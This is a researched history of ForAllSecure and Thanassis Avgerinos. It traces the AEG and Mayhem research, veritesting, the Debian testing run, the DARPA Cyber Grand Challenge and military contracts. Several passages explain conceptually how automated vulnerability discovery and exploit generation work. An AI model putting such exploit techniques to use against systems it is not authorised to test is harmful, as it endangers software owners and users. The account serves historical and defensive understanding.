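# Thanassis Avgerinos and the founding and commercialization of ForAllSecure

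## The Carnegie Mellon research and the founding of the company, to 2014

Thanassis Avgerinos is a computer scientist who founded ForAllSecure, a software security company in Pittsburgh, with David Brumley and Alexandre Rebert. The company grew out of their research at Carnegie Mellon University on programs that find security flaws in other programs. Its system, Mayhem, won the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between machines that the US defense research agency DARPA held in 2016. The security firm Bugcrowd bought the company in 2025. The name Mayhem refers to a research system from 2012, the machine that entered the contest, and the product that the company sold afterwards.

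Avgerinos studied electrical and computer engineering at the National Technical University of Athens from 2004 to 2009. His thesis there, according to an early personal page, was on automatic refactoring, in which a program tidies up other programs' code without changing what they do. In September 2009 he moved to Carnegie Mellon, where he completed a doctorate under Brumley in 2014. Brumley had earned his own doctorate there in 2008 and stayed on as a professor. Rebert was a graduate student who, according to Carnegie Mellon, received his master's degree in 2015, when the company already existed.

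### Guessing and solving

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. An exploit is an input that uses a vulnerability to do what the attacker wants, which proves that the vulnerability is real. Developers remove or block a vulnerability with a patch, but they have to know about it first, and most bugs are not vulnerabilities. Finding vulnerabilities is even harder for outsiders, who usually have only the binary, the form of the program that a computer runs, and not the source code that its developers wrote.

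Two common ways to search for software flaws automatically are fuzzing and symbolic execution. Fuzzing means running a program on very many generated inputs and watching for crashes. Symbolic execution means turning the program's steps into logical formulas and solving them for an input that reaches a chosen point. For example, a program might read a 32-bit number x and crash only when x + 3 = 17. There are 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible inputs, so random guessing at 500 runs a second would take about 99 days on average to find the crash. A symbolic executor leaves x as an unknown, derives the condition x + 3 = 17 and passes it to a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a formula. The solver returns 14 at once. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) gives a similar example of a backdoor hidden in a login check, which random testing may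 never find.

If the program crashed on every x above 1,000 instead, nearly any guess would trigger the crash and the solver would be unnecessary. In a company history for ForAllSecure, Brumley wrote that fuzzing runs hundreds of tests per second, while symbolic execution takes seconds or longer for each run. These differences are the reason to use both, with a fuzzer running all the time and a solver handling the narrow conditions that guessing misses. Avgerinos's research up to 2014 was mostly about symbolic execution.

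### The 2011 exploit paper and its critics

The group's first system to draw attention outside universities was AEG, short for automatic exploit generation. It searched a program's source code for a vulnerability and wrote an exploit for it. *AEG* (Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues, 2011) reported 16 working exploits from 14 open-source projects, two of them for previously unknown vulnerabilities.

The paper was already online in December 2010, and professional exploit writers disliked it. Dave Aitel, who had founded the security firm Immunity in 2002 according to Dark Reading's *Dave Aitel & Alex McGeorge*, posted what he called a peer review to a mailing list. Aitel wrote that the group had automated trivial problems and then announced that it had changed the world. He objected most to the introduction, which claimed that practical exploit generation "fundamentally changes the perceived capabilities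 of attackers". He also mocked the two new finds because the software was old, but he misidentified one of the programs as iwconfig, when the abstract he pasted into the same message lists htget.

Miller (2010), a security researcher replying on the list, summarized the complaint in five points. AEG needed source code, could not handle flaws in the heap (the memory a program requests as it runs), and could not bypass three standard defenses: stack canaries, which detect overwritten memory; ASLR, which shuffles memory addresses; and DEP, which stops data from running as code.

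The longest attack came from Sean Heelan, who worked at Immunity and had built an exploit generator for his own thesis. In *Misleading the Public for Fun and Profit*, Heelan (2010) argued that the bugs AEG found were easy ones and that beginners in Immunity's basic class wrote exploits of that quality within days. He reckoned that his own tool would have needed at least two more years of work to become a useful aid to a skilled person, let alone a replacement. He also had technical objections. When an overflow overwrites a pointer (a stored memory address) that the program still needs, AEG wrote back the pointer's value from an earlier run. That fails if the pointer leads into the heap, where addresses tend to differ from run to run. In a second message, Aitel (2010) gave a few lines of code that showed the problem. Vanegue (2010) was less hostile. He found the formal research to be of high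 quality, though he understood the annoyance at some of its claims.

The group replied on a web page that there was "no legitimate complaint about the research itself", as quoted by Aitel. Heelan (2010) told the list that he had emailed his technical points to the group and been asked for a phone call. He said he declined because he preferred to argue such matters in writing, and then heard nothing more.

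Years later, Brumley gave his side to the podcast host Brett, in *From Research to Reality*. He named nobody, but recalled "sweating over Christmas" while the founder of a reasonable company made fun of the work in a long blog post. Aitel was the founder and Heelan wrote the blog post, so Brumley may have confused the two. He replied that the group had known the limitations all along, and that the purpose of such research is incremental progress. That is a fair answer to Miller's list, but a weaker defense of the introduction, which had promised much more than incremental progress. The group also scaled back its claims about heap flaws. In 2011 it had called the extension to them straightforward, but a year later it listed them as future work and called it an open question whether its methods would scale to such exploits in bigger programs.

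### Mayhem, 2012

The next system did not need source code, which removed one item from Miller's list. Sang Kil Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues described it in 2012 in *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*. In the paper, they credited Heelan as the first to describe how to turn a crashing input into an exploit automatically. Cha, the first author, did not become one of the company's founders.

Much of the work went into managing memory. Each time a program makes a decision that depends on its input, execution splits into two possible paths, each with its own formula. Older symbolic executors either followed one path at a time, restarting the program for each, which took little memory but repeated work, or kept every path open at once until memory ran out. Mayhem began by keeping paths open and, on reaching a memory limit, saved some of them to disk, storing each path's formula but not the full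 state of the running program. To resume a path, it picked an input that satisfied the formula and ran the program normally up to the place where it had stopped, which is much faster than repeating the symbolic work. On the small utility echo, with six bytes of unknown input, keeping all paths open took about 25 seconds, while following one at a time took 1,400. In an hour-long trial on a Windows program, Mayhem's combined method ran ten times faster than the one-at-a-time method.

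A different problem arises when the input determines which memory address the program reads. Software that converts capitals to lower case, for example, looks up each character in a 256-entry table, so if the character is unknown, the address is too. Earlier tools either picked one address and missed whatever depended on the others, or treated all of memory as unknown, which made the formulas very slow to solve. Mayhem calculated the lowest and highest addresses that the input could reach and put only that slice of memory into the formula. It also looked for patterns within the slice. The entries of the lower-case table lie on straight lines, so three expressions could replace all 256. Mayhem still picked one address for writes to memory and for reads that could range too widely. Without its method for the remaining reads, it failed to produce exploits for more than 40 percent of the test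 programs, even after several hours.

Finally, wherever the input could influence which instruction the computer would run next, Mayhem added the conditions for a successful attack to the path's formula. These were that the attacker controls the next address and that the attacker's code is at that address. Any solution to the combined formula is an exploit. Mayhem reported a vulnerability only with a working exploit, which ruled out false alarms but left out flaws that it could not exploit.

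For the test, the researchers collected 29 programs that they knew to be vulnerable, 22 for Linux and seven for Windows. Mayhem produced an exploit for every one, taking from 1.9 seconds to nearly four hours, and two of the vulnerabilities were new. Because the programs were chosen for their flaws, the result shows that Mayhem could build exploits but gives little indication of how often it would find a flaw in a program picked at random. For ten of the 29, including six of the seven Windows programs, the researchers also gave Mayhem details of an input that already crashed the program. In a side experiment, they gradually removed such hints and found that removing a single character could make Mayhem miss the flaw within the time limit.

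Cha and colleagues acknowledged other limits. Mayhem could handle only about 30 Linux system calls (requests from a program to the operating system) and 12 Windows library calls, and it could not analyze programs whose parallel threads interact. It also did not try to bypass ASLR or DEP. Avgerinos and Brumley had worked on a separate tool, Q, that could often modify a blocked exploit to evade both defenses, but the group did not connect it to Mayhem. Avgerinos lists a "Test of Time" award for the paper from the IEEE security conference in 2022.

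### Veritesting

Saving paths to disk does not reduce their number. Twenty two-way branches in a row give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, paths, and each further branch doubles the number. *Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting* (2014), which Avgerinos wrote as first author with Rebert and colleagues, addresses this problem. Its example is a seven-line program with 2¹⁰⁰ paths that reads 100 characters, counts the letter B and goes wrong only if the count is exactly 75. Four existing tools, including the 2012 Mayhem, failed to find the bug within an hour, while veritesting found it in 47 seconds.

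It does so by merging paths. Suppose a program sets y to 42 if x is greater than 1, and to 17 otherwise. A path-by-path tool makes two copies of the program's state and continues with each. Veritesting keeps one copy, in which y is "42 if x > 1, else 17". Twenty such branches make one formula longer instead of producing a million copies. Merging doesn't work on some code, such as system calls and jumps whose destination is unclear in advance. So at a branch that depends on the input, the system maps the code ahead, merges the paths up to the nearest code it can't merge, and continues path by path from there.

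Veritesting gives the solver harder formulas. The solver's share of the running time rose from 19 to 63 percent, and more analyses ran out of time. Even so, over 1,023 programs from a standard Linux installation, with 30 minutes for each, veritesting found 148 bugs, compared with 76 for the older method. It reached more of the code in 446 programs and less in 206.

ForAllSecure later described this research as the first to break the "exponential cliff" and said it built its formulas without forking into separate paths. The 2014 paper makes more modest claims. It credits earlier researchers by name with merging paths and presents the switching back and forth as its own contribution. The system it describes still forked wherever merging stopped. A "Technical Perspective" commentary in *Communications of the ACM* called veritesting an effective technique for the scaling problem.

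### Every program in Debian

Debian is a free version of Linux with tens of thousands of programs in its archive, and the group decided to test them all. In June 2013, Rebert (2013) told Debian's developer list that Mayhem had tested about 23,000 binaries and reported thousands of crashes, and that his team planned to file about 1,200 bug reports. Seifried (2013), in *1.2k bug reports for Debian, some may be security*, shared the news with a security mailing list, where Rebert (2013) confirmed that most of the bugs had no security implications, though some probably did. One Debian developer, Pérez Meyer (2013), regretted that Mayhem was not open source, because outsiders could not check the testing. But the reports did include the crashing inputs, and by the time of the 2014 paper the team had reported 1,043 crashes, none of which had been marked unreproducible in Debian's bug tracker.

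That paper covers a larger run of MergePoint, which is Mayhem with veritesting added. Brumley has since given bigger numbers in the company history and in a 2018 article for a professional magazine, *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*.

| | Avgerinos and colleagues, 2014 | Brumley, 2018 | ForAllSecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 33,248 | 37,391 | over 38,000 |
| Crashes | 2,365,154 | 2.6 million | 2.6 million |
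| Distinct bugs | 11,687 | 13,875 | 13,875 |
| Exploits giving control | 152 | 250 | not stated |
| Computing time | 18 months | 3 years | not stated |
| Cost | $0.28 per unique crash | $0.28 per bug, $21 per exploit | $0.28 per vulnerability |
| Computers | private cluster | Amazon | Amazon |

The higher counts may come from a later and larger run, but that would not explain the costs. The 2014 paper gives $0.28 as what each unique crash would have cost "had we run our experiments" on Amazon's rented computers, but the experiments ran on a private cluster of 100 virtual machines. Brumley's $21 per exploit also fits the older counts better than his own. At $0.28 each, 11,687 bugs come to about $3,270, which is $21.50 for each of 152 exploits. His 13,875 bugs and 250 exploits would give $15.50. It looks as though he attached an estimate for the earlier run to the results of a later one, and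 the estimate came to be presented as an actual expense.

Brumley's figures for computing time are also inconsistent. He equates three years of computing with five minutes per application, but three years spread over 37,391 programs is about 42 minutes each. Five minutes each would have taken a little over four months. The 2014 paper gives the work as 18 months of computing, but its table of totals lists 235.6 million seconds of run time, or about seven and a half years.

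The 28 cents was the cost of finding each distinct bug that crashed a program, though ForAllSecure describes it as the cost of discovering and proving a new vulnerability. The researchers confirmed working exploits for only 152 of the 11,687 bugs, or 1.3 percent. Reid, an outside researcher, calls the measure imperfect in a set of notes, *Enhancing symbolic execution with veritesting*, because prices change and sorting crashes into distinct bugs is inexact, but considers it probably one of the key numbers for deciding how long to run such a tool. The repairs may be the firmest result. Debian's maintainers had fixed 162 of the bugs when the paper went to press and 202 by August 2014, according to Avgerinos's doctoral thesis, *Exploiting Trade-offs in Symbolic Execution for Identifying Security Bugs* (2014).

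### From laboratory to company

Papers and mailing lists from the time document the research, but the story of the company's beginnings comes mostly from the company itself, long afterwards. In *The Story of Mayhem*, on the ForAllSecure blog, Mastilak (2021) dates the name Mayhem to 2011, when Avgerinos and Rebert were students. "We wanted a name for a system that 'breaks' programs," Avgerinos recalled. Mastilak adds that they had in mind chaos engineering, Netflix's practice of deliberately disrupting its own systems to test whether they hold up. She also describes the 2011 technology as fuzzing combined with symbolic execution. That description fits the later product better than the system in the 2012 paper, which relied on symbolic execution.

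Carnegie Mellon University says the three founded ForAllSecure in 2012. For some time the company and the laboratory were hard to tell apart. A July 2013 Debian bug report from Rebert, Avgerinos and colleagues carries a forallsecure.com address but is signed by "The Mayhem Team" at the university, with Cha and a fifth researcher, Manuel Egele, among the names. Avgerinos dates his work as "Founder and Developer" from July 2014, the month after he left the university.

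ForAllSecure lists four US patents on the founders' work, all owned by Carnegie Mellon and licensed exclusively to the company. A patent application on veritesting (Avgerinos, Rebert and Brumley, 2015) names the three as inventors and the university as applicant, and goes back to a first filing in May 2014. Public money had paid for much of the research. Cha and colleagues thank DARPA and the National Science Foundation for grants, so DARPA was supporting the group years before it held its contest.

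There is little trace of business before the contest. In June 2013 Rebert told Debian's developers (2013) that the team was considering offering Mayhem as a web service, and that he would love to see it check every new package release automatically. Neither Brumley's accounts nor Avgerinos's pages mention a paying customer or an investor from those years, and Brumley told Brett that the prize money from 2016 seeded the company. In 2014 Avgerinos announced on his page that he had finished his doctorate and started ForAllSecure. The only project he named was the Cyber Grand Challenge, and he invited readers to join.

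## The DARPA contest and the decision to sell Mayhem as a product, 2014–2019

The contest that Avgerinos was recruiting for in 2014 asked teams to build machines that could attack and defend software on their own. DARPA had announced it in October 2013, according to Musca's *The Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016). It was modeled on capture the flag, a game in which teams of hackers protect their own copies of a set of programs while breaking into everyone else's. Carnegie Mellon University reports that more than 100 teams entered and that each of the seven finalists received $750,000 to prepare. DARPA was therefore paying for the work well before it awarded any prize money, which Brumley's account that the prize money seeded the company leaves out. Rebert told Vamosi on *The Hacker Mind Podcast*, the company's own series, that the contest had provided funding for two years of research.

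### The rules

DARPA wrote new programs for the contest, full of deliberate flaws, instead of using ordinary software. They ran on DECREE, a simplified operating system with only seven system calls, whereas even the 2012 Mayhem could handle about 30 of Linux's. Musca explains that DARPA wanted programs that nobody had seen before and that behaved the same way every time, with flaws that could do no harm on real computers. Tyler Nighswander, a ForAllSecure engineer, told Vamosi that the new system also stopped teams from bringing tools they already had. Researchers in this field usually test their tools on different programs, which makes the results hard to compare, and Brooks (2017) welcomed the contest programs as a common standard in *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques*.

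To score against a rival, a machine had to submit a "proof of vulnerability", an input that either leaked secret data or showed control over the next instruction and one other register (a small storage slot in the processor). It was an exploit without the final step of running an attacker's code. Brumley says in ForAllSecure's interview transcript, *Open Source Security Podcast EP. 151* (2019), that DARPA avoided the word "exploit" because paying university researchers to develop exploits would have looked bad.

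The scoring made patching risky. For each program in each round, DARPA multiplied scores for availability, security and evaluation, then multiplied the result by 100. Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a patch broke the program or slowed it by more than 5 percent. Security was 2 if no rival exploited the program and 1 if one did. Evaluation ran from 1 to 2, depending on how many rivals the machine itself had exploited. The analyst fuzyll, who had a small part in another entrant's early contest work, reconstructed this formula in *the only winning move* (2016), and the third-placed team later confirmed it.

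| State of one program in one round | Points |
|---|---|
| Running normally, nobody exploits it | 200 |
| Running normally, a rival exploits it | 100 |
| Offline while a patch goes in | 0 |
| Nobody exploits it, and the machine exploits every rival | 400 |

A patch took the program offline for a round. If a rival was exploiting the program, a team with a perfect patch lost 100 points in that round but gained an extra 100 in every later one, so it soon made up the loss. If nobody was attacking the program, the team lost 200 points and never recovered them.

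DARPA also gave every patch to all the other machines, so a careless patch could show rivals what it had left open. Brumley says ForAllSecure hid an attack in its patches that targeted QEMU, an emulator rivals might use to study them. DARPA then clarified that the rules forbade this, and the team removed the attack the day before the contest.

### The contest version of Mayhem

Brooks's survey names Mayhem as a contest winner but takes its technical description from the 2012 paper. The version that competed was a much larger system than the one in that paper. In ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software*, one of the company's engineers wrote that the team spent thousands of hours over two years extending Mayhem, especially its symbolic executor.

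Mayhem found flaws by running a fuzzer and a symbolic executor side by side and passing inputs between them. If a program checks for an exact code word and then mishandles the rest of its input, the symbolic executor can work out the code word, and the fuzzer can then test the code after the check with thousands of inputs. Brumley reports that fuzzing made the final discovery for 67 percent of the bugs and symbolic execution for 33 percent, but that the fuzzer often succeeded only because the symbolic executor had first reached the right place. He had expected to look for the single best technique but concluded that a combination would always do better. Other components turned the resulting crashes into proofs of vulnerability.

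Patching was new to the team. Mayhem could harden a whole program with general protections, whether or not it had found a flaw, or it could add a safety check where a crash occurred. Both methods required rewriting a binary without its source code, which can easily break the program. So as soon as a program arrived, Mayhem began generating regression tests by recording how the original behaved on a set of inputs. It replayed those inputs on each candidate patch and measured what had changed and how much slower the program had become.

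The last component decided whether to use a patch at all. Rebert, the team captain, recalled that rivals exploited fewer than half of the programs, so the ideal was to patch only those that someone was about to attack. Mayhem looked for clues such as how quickly it had found a bug, since rivals would probably also find one that had taken it only seconds. When it had an input that crashed a program but could not turn it into an exploit, it sent the input anyway to try to make a rival waste a round on a patch.

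Brumley believes that the regression tests, which he calls "QA", were one reason for the win. He says on the ForAllSecure blog that other teams had great techniques for finding and fixing flaws, but that Mayhem was better at deciding which fixes were worth their drawbacks.

### The final

The final took place in a Las Vegas ballroom on August 4, 2016. It ran for 96 rounds in a little over nine hours, according to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event. The teams could watch but not touch their machines.

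Partway through the contest, ForAllSecure's engineers noticed that Mayhem had stopped sending anything and asked to restart it. DARPA checked its own equipment, found no fault and refused, since a machine that needed help was not autonomous. Nighswander suspects that Mayhem had fallen behind in processing data and was submitting answers for rounds that had already ended, perhaps because of a failing disk, but the team had kept few logs and never found out. Ned Williamson, another engineer, said they had never done a practice run that long. The team thought it had lost and started giving away its T-shirts.

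Mayhem won the DARPA contest with 270,042 points, ahead of the team TECHx's Xandra, which scored 262,036. DARPA awarded ForAllSecure $2 million and TECHx $1 million (DARPA, 2016). Shellphish, a team from Santa Barbara, won the third prize of $750,000 with its machine, Mechanical Phish.

*Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* (Zurier, 2016) reported Mayhem's breakdown the next day, and Computerworld wrote that the machine had been out of action for most of the last 30 rounds. Mayhem still won comfortably. According to fuzyll's round-by-round figures, it led Xandra by 9,746 points with 30 rounds left and finished 8,006 ahead. An inactive machine still collected 200 points a round for every program that nobody exploited, and it didn't risk breaking one with a patch. Rebert also attributes the win to a big early lead and a scoring system that was lenient toward inactive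 machines.

Fuzyll also calculated the score of an imaginary machine that did nothing. It came to 258,500 points, enough for third place. That is probably somewhat too high, since some exploits that failed against patched rivals would have worked on a machine that never patched. By this comparison, Mayhem gained its whole lead over the idle machine in the first 38 rounds and did not beat it in any of the remaining 58. The slowdown may have started before the team noticed, or Mayhem may have run out of programs it could exploit.

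The same figures give some support to Brumley's view of the regression tests. Rubeus, the machine from the defense contractor Raytheon, fell to 744 points in one round and Mechanical Phish to 850 in another, while Mayhem never dropped below 2,200 in a round with the usual 15 programs. Computerworld described a Rubeus patch that used enough computing power to slow other programs on the server. But Xandra also avoided such low scores in full rounds, so careful patching alone does not explain why Mayhem finished first and Xandra second.

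### Against human teams

The win earned Mayhem a place in that weekend's capture-the-flag contest at the hacker conference DEF CON, where the other 14 teams were human. Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge for DARPA, predicted that anything better than last place "would be shocking".

Mayhem came last with 72,047 points, against 113,555 for the winners and 73,368 for the team just above it, according to the organizers, LegitBS (2016). They said it had been ahead of human teams many times during the game. The company's podcast later put the gap to the next team at 300 points, but the official difference is 1,321.

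Nighswander told Vamosi that the DEF CON contest had about a dozen programs, all very difficult, while the earlier machines-only final had around 100, most of them easier. A technical mismatch also hurt Mayhem. Both contests gave players a record of the network traffic reaching their programs, from which they could copy rivals' attacks, but the DEF CON version reversed the sender and receiver. Human players noticed this and swapped them back. Mayhem could not interpret the data until Rebert spent a night during the contest changing its code. The organizers allowed such help, so Mayhem's final score partly reflects human work.

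Mayhem had one success that impressed its opponents. The winning team, PPP, had found a bug that let them write a single zero byte in the wrong place, but judged it too awkward to exploit. Mayhem exploited it in several steps, using the misplaced byte to scramble the program's variables and then attacking the program again in that state. PPP's players also copied some of Mayhem's patches. They were not neutral witnesses, because PPP is Carnegie Mellon's hacking team, Brumley was its faculty mentor, and Nighswander and Williamson played for it.

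### Avgerinos's part

Carnegie Mellon lists Avgerinos among the eight members of the winning team, with Brumley, Rebert, Nighswander, Williamson, John Davis, Ryan Goulden and Chelsea Mastilak. All of them except Mastilak wrote "The Mayhem Cyber Reasoning System" (2018), an article in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy*. Avgerinos's name comes first, but the order is alphabetical and doesn't show who did the most.

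Who built which part of Mayhem is harder to establish. Rebert was captain and dealt with the press during the final, and Williamson worked on turning Mayhem's findings into usable exploits. Avgerinos's professional biography mentions the first Mayhem prototype at the university and his later post as vice president of engineering, but no particular part of the contest machine. His clearest link to the machine is his research. Shortly after the contest, Musca assumed, based on the group's papers and patents, that Mayhem's symbolic executor used the path-merging method from the 2014 paper on which Avgerinos was first author. That is likely, given how much work the team put into the executor.

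### From prize to product

ForAllSecure said in *Mayhem Wins DARPA CGC* (2016) that it would use the $2 million to keep working toward automatic checks of the world's software. Brumley told Carnegie Mellon that he wanted to bring the technology to consumers soon, to protect the personal information in devices such as phones and thermostats. He said antivirus software could catch an infection, but people had no way to know whether a program was safe in the first place.

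His later accounts of what followed do not quite match. On the company's blog, he describes an overwhelming response from many industries and an undeniable market need, after which design began. In the 2019 interview, he recalls about eight months of "wandering in the wind" while the company wondered what to do. DARPA's job was to show that something was possible, not to carry it further, and the company found a way forward only in 2017, when the Defense Innovation Unit became a design partner. Both accounts can be true if the early interest came mostly from companies that were curious but not ready to pay. The interview account is probably more reliable because it flatters the company less.

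Meanwhile, the engineers tried the technology on real programs. One engineer chose objdump, a tool that displays the contents of binaries, because other people had already fuzzed it heavily and reports of new bugs had become rare. In about 60 hours on one workstation, Mayhem found a dozen more, three of which corrupted memory and might have let an attacker run code. The bugs have public identifiers from 2017, and the maintainer fixed them. This result is better evidence of Mayhem's commercial prospects than the contest was, since nobody had planted these flaws. The process was not autonomous, though, because the engineer picked the target, sorted the crashes every morning and reported them by hand.

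ForAllSecure put the prize money into turning the contest machine into a product, but soon found that it could not bring the whole machine to market. Potential customers most wanted the parts that found defects, generated test suites and checked patches for side effects. In ForAllSecure's *Mayhem Moves To Production With The Department Of Defense*, Brumley says that finding flaws, patching them and choosing a strategy would each take years to make usable, and that design partners had taught the company to start with finding flaws. He also hoped that developers, who dislike writing regression tests, would value a tool that wrote the tests for them, but in 2019 he called this "still up in the air".

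Free fuzzers already existed, so the company also had to offer something they lacked. Brumley compared Mayhem with AFL, the best-known free fuzzer, which he praised. AFL feeds a program input through a file, but many important programs, such as web servers, take input from a network connection. ForAllSecure worked on testing those programs without modifying them, running more tests at once, and giving users a command to reproduce each crash.

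Automatic patching was the largest omission. Brumley wrote that the world was not ready for it, "not for tech reasons, but for legal reasons". Software usually comes with a license agreement, and lawyers thought that customers who used a tool to rewrite a vendor's program might violate that agreement or lose the right to support, even if the patch worked perfectly. Brumley believed the company could solve this problem but did not explain how.

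The legal objection is plausible for software that a customer has bought, but it does not apply to companies testing their own code. Many of Mayhem's intended users were developers, who had less need for automatic patching because they could correct the source code themselves. There was also a technical obstacle, despite what Brumley wrote. In the 2019 interview, he described companies that wanted the contest technology but had no automatic tests of their own. One tested its software by flying it on a vehicle. He turned such customers away because he would not alter a program when nobody could check the result first. DARPA had supplied such tests in the contest. In 2021, Mastilak confirmed that the product still did not patch automatically.

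Supporting real operating systems was the other big expense. DARPA had delivered its programs in a standard, ready-to-run form, but a commercial tool had to accept whatever programs customers had and handle the full complexity of the operating system. ForAllSecure therefore began with Linux alone. The first version looked mainly for memory errors in C and C++ programs, the kind the contest had rewarded. Brumley set aside the ability to attack other machines, according to Packet Storm's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs For The Pentagon*.

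### The founders' aims and the 2019 product

A few weeks before the final, Avgerinos said in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Professor To Compete in Computer Vs. Computer Hacking* that the founders wanted to make software safer by building better tools, particularly one that would automatically find security bugs "before the bad guys do" and also fix them. The contest machine did both, within DARPA's artificial environment. The 2019 product found some kinds of flaws on one operating system and left the fixing to people.

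In the same article, Brumley said that only a program's developer could check its security and that he wanted to "free that ability for everyone", which was the reason for working on binaries. The product fell further short of this aim. By June 2019 Brumley counted Mayhem among the products that were shipping, but he admitted that they all tended to work best when the developer took part. He was also seeking customers among modern software companies, which often had the best security already but could adopt new technology most easily. He said he had found unknown flaws in vendors' programs without the vendors' help, so the method could work without the developer. But he was an expert with years of practice, and the consumers he had spoken of in 2016 still had no product to buy.

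A more modest version appeared the day after the final in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU-spinoff ForAllSecure wins $2 million top prize* (2016), where Brumley spoke of finding exploitable bugs in all kinds of software "so they can be fixed before attackers use them". His statement doesn't specify who would fix the bugs, and it is the closest of the early statements to what the company went on to sell.

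The later slogan, "Autonomously check and protect the world's software," was the most ambitious. On the ForAllSecure blog, Brumley traced it to his time as a security officer at Stanford from 1998, when he was always reacting to attackers and pleading with users to install updates without being able to tell them what else an update might break. The product addressed part of that problem, because its regression tests could show whether a new version still worked. But it did not protect programs by itself, and customers had to do more to set it up than they did for tools that only scan code. Brumley told interviewers in 2019 that it would be about 15 years before people could buy a computer system able to defend itself.

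## Work for the Defense Innovation Unit and the US military, from 2017

While ForAllSecure was looking for a market, parts of the Pentagon were looking for ways to apply the contest technology to weapon systems. Six months after the final, Booher's *Understanding and Securing DoD Weapon Systems* (2017) listed DARPA, the Air Force, the Navy, Cyber Command and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) as investors in tools from the contest. Booher, an officer who worked for both Cyber Command and DIU, argued that relying on teams of hackers was expensive and did not scale. A Senate committee had also suggested that the Pentagon explore "automated exploit generation and vulnerability identification" of the kind seen in the contest, according to ForAllSecure's case study *How Mayhem Revolutionized U.S. Department of Defense Weapon Systems Security*.

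### How a trial becomes a contract

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) opened in Silicon Valley in 2015 to bring commercial technology into the military. Its *2020 Annual Report* (2020) describes how it works. A military organization brings DIU a problem, and DIU posts a description of it online. Companies reply with about five pages or a short slide deck. DIU invites a few of them to present their ideas, then signs a prototype agreement with one or more to pay for a trial with military users. If the trial succeeds, the military can give the company a production contract without another competition.

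DIU pays for little of this itself. Doubleday (2020), in *Pentagon's Silicon Valley outfit seeks to shift from 'experimental' to 'transformative'*, reported that other military organizations funded 94 percent of DIU's projects from 2016 to 2018, and that its research budget for 2020 was $46 million. A company with a successful prototype therefore still needs to find a military office with money to spend.

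ForAllSecure signed its prototype agreement in 2017. CyberScoop's *The tech behind the DARPA Grand Challenge winner will now be used*, the first report of the agreement, described a two-year, seven-figure contract to apply Mayhem to military systems, including Navy ships and aircraft. The contract was part of a project called Voltron. The Defense Innovation Unit later put its value at $6.3 million, roughly twice the average for the unit's prototype contracts up to 2020.

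Brumley told CyberScoop that the military was mainly interested in Mayhem's "self-healing", its ability to create, test and apply patches. The contract listed custom patching among its uses, and CyberScoop reported that Mayhem would soon work on Windows. The product that came out of the trial had neither patching nor Windows support. For Windows programs, DIU turned to GrammaTech. DIU's catalogue page, *GrammaTech, Inc*, describes a tool that can also apply patches.

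ForAllSecure's case study presents Mayhem as the military's "best solution" for finding flaws and deploying patches in real time. DIU's documents do not rank the two suppliers, ForAllSecure and GrammaTech, and they attribute patching only to GrammaTech's tool.

### Old weapons and few experts

The Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programs for Congress, reviewed reports of weapons tests from 2012 to 2017 for *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). Military testers had routinely found flaws that could stop a weapon under development from doing its job. They took control of systems with fairly simple tools and mostly went unnoticed. Officials in charge of the weapons believed they were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic. Because the tests were limited, the auditors thought the known flaws were probably a fraction of the total.

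Mayhem could help with only part of this, because some of the testers' success came from poorly managed passwords and unencrypted communications, which a tool that looks for crashing inputs would not detect. It was better suited to finding unknown errors in the code. The auditors noted that many weapons contain commercial software and inherit its flaws. Mayhem could search such software without its source code.

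Brumley was more concerned with old weapons than with the new ones GAO had mainly looked at. On the ForAllSecure blog in 2020, he pointed out that the F-15 fighter's design was more than 45 years old and predated the Morris worm, an early self-spreading internet program. The F-22 first flew in 1997, before researchers had widely studied format string vulnerabilities, a class of flaw in how programs handle text. He did not think the designers had been careless, because they could not have defended against attacks that nobody had yet invented. He argued that the military would therefore have to keep testing its weapons for as long as it used them.

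It had few people to do so. DIU wrote of a "small cadre of experts" and claimed that Mayhem removed the need for a fully staffed team of analysts. Ruoyu Wang, a professor at Arizona State University who had competed against Mayhem in 2016, said in the 2020 WIRED article on Packet Storm that such tools were useful but could not understand what a program was meant to do, and were little help with complex software. Lieutenant Colonel Ben Quimby, who managed cyber products at DIU, made a smaller claim than his organization, telling Doubleday that small teams liked Voltron's tools because they made their work more efficient.

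On its catalogue page about the company, *ForAllSecure*, DIU also wrote that the military's methods for finding unknown flaws do not scale, "which is estimated to be a $1.79 trillion problem", and linked to two GAO reports. But in GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2021), $1.79 trillion is the amount the Pentagon planned to invest in its most expensive weapon programs. The figure does not measure the cost of flaws in those weapons or the damage an attacker could do.

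The same thing had happened to an earlier figure. In its 2018 report, GAO put planned spending on major weapons at $1.66 trillion. *Could these 5 projects transform defense* (Reichmann, 2019), an article about DIU's projects, presented this as the value of the weapons that GAO had found to be at risk of cyberattack. That is less misleading than DIU's wording, since testers had found serious flaws in nearly all the weapons they examined, but a flaw does not put a weapon's entire value at risk.

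### The airliner test

The trial's best-known result was a vulnerability in the control software of a passenger plane that also has a military version. According to the article on Packet Storm, ForAllSecure had to search the software to prove Mayhem's worth. Mayhem found the vulnerability within minutes, and the manufacturer confirmed and fixed it. DIU separately told Doubleday that Voltron's tools could find unknown flaws in aircraft software within minutes, which may refer to the same test.

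The manufacturer's fix is good evidence that the flaw was real. Its seriousness is harder to judge, because neither article names the plane or explains what an attacker could have done. The articles also don't say how long people spent preparing the software for the test, which can take much longer than the search itself.

### Why the military came first

Brumley gave business reasons on the ForAllSecure blog for starting with the military. New technology is expensive at first, so a company needs early customers for whom it is worth more than it costs to develop. A flaw in a weapon can endanger a mission as well as cost money, so the military could justify paying far more than "$5/month".

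He also saw the Pentagon as many buyers, since its units buy separately and have different jobs. Within the Navy alone, he said, some of Mayhem's users worked on cybersecurity, some developed software, and others checked whether purchases were fit for use. The military also shared many needs with industry, so the company could later sell much of the same product to makers of cars and aircraft.

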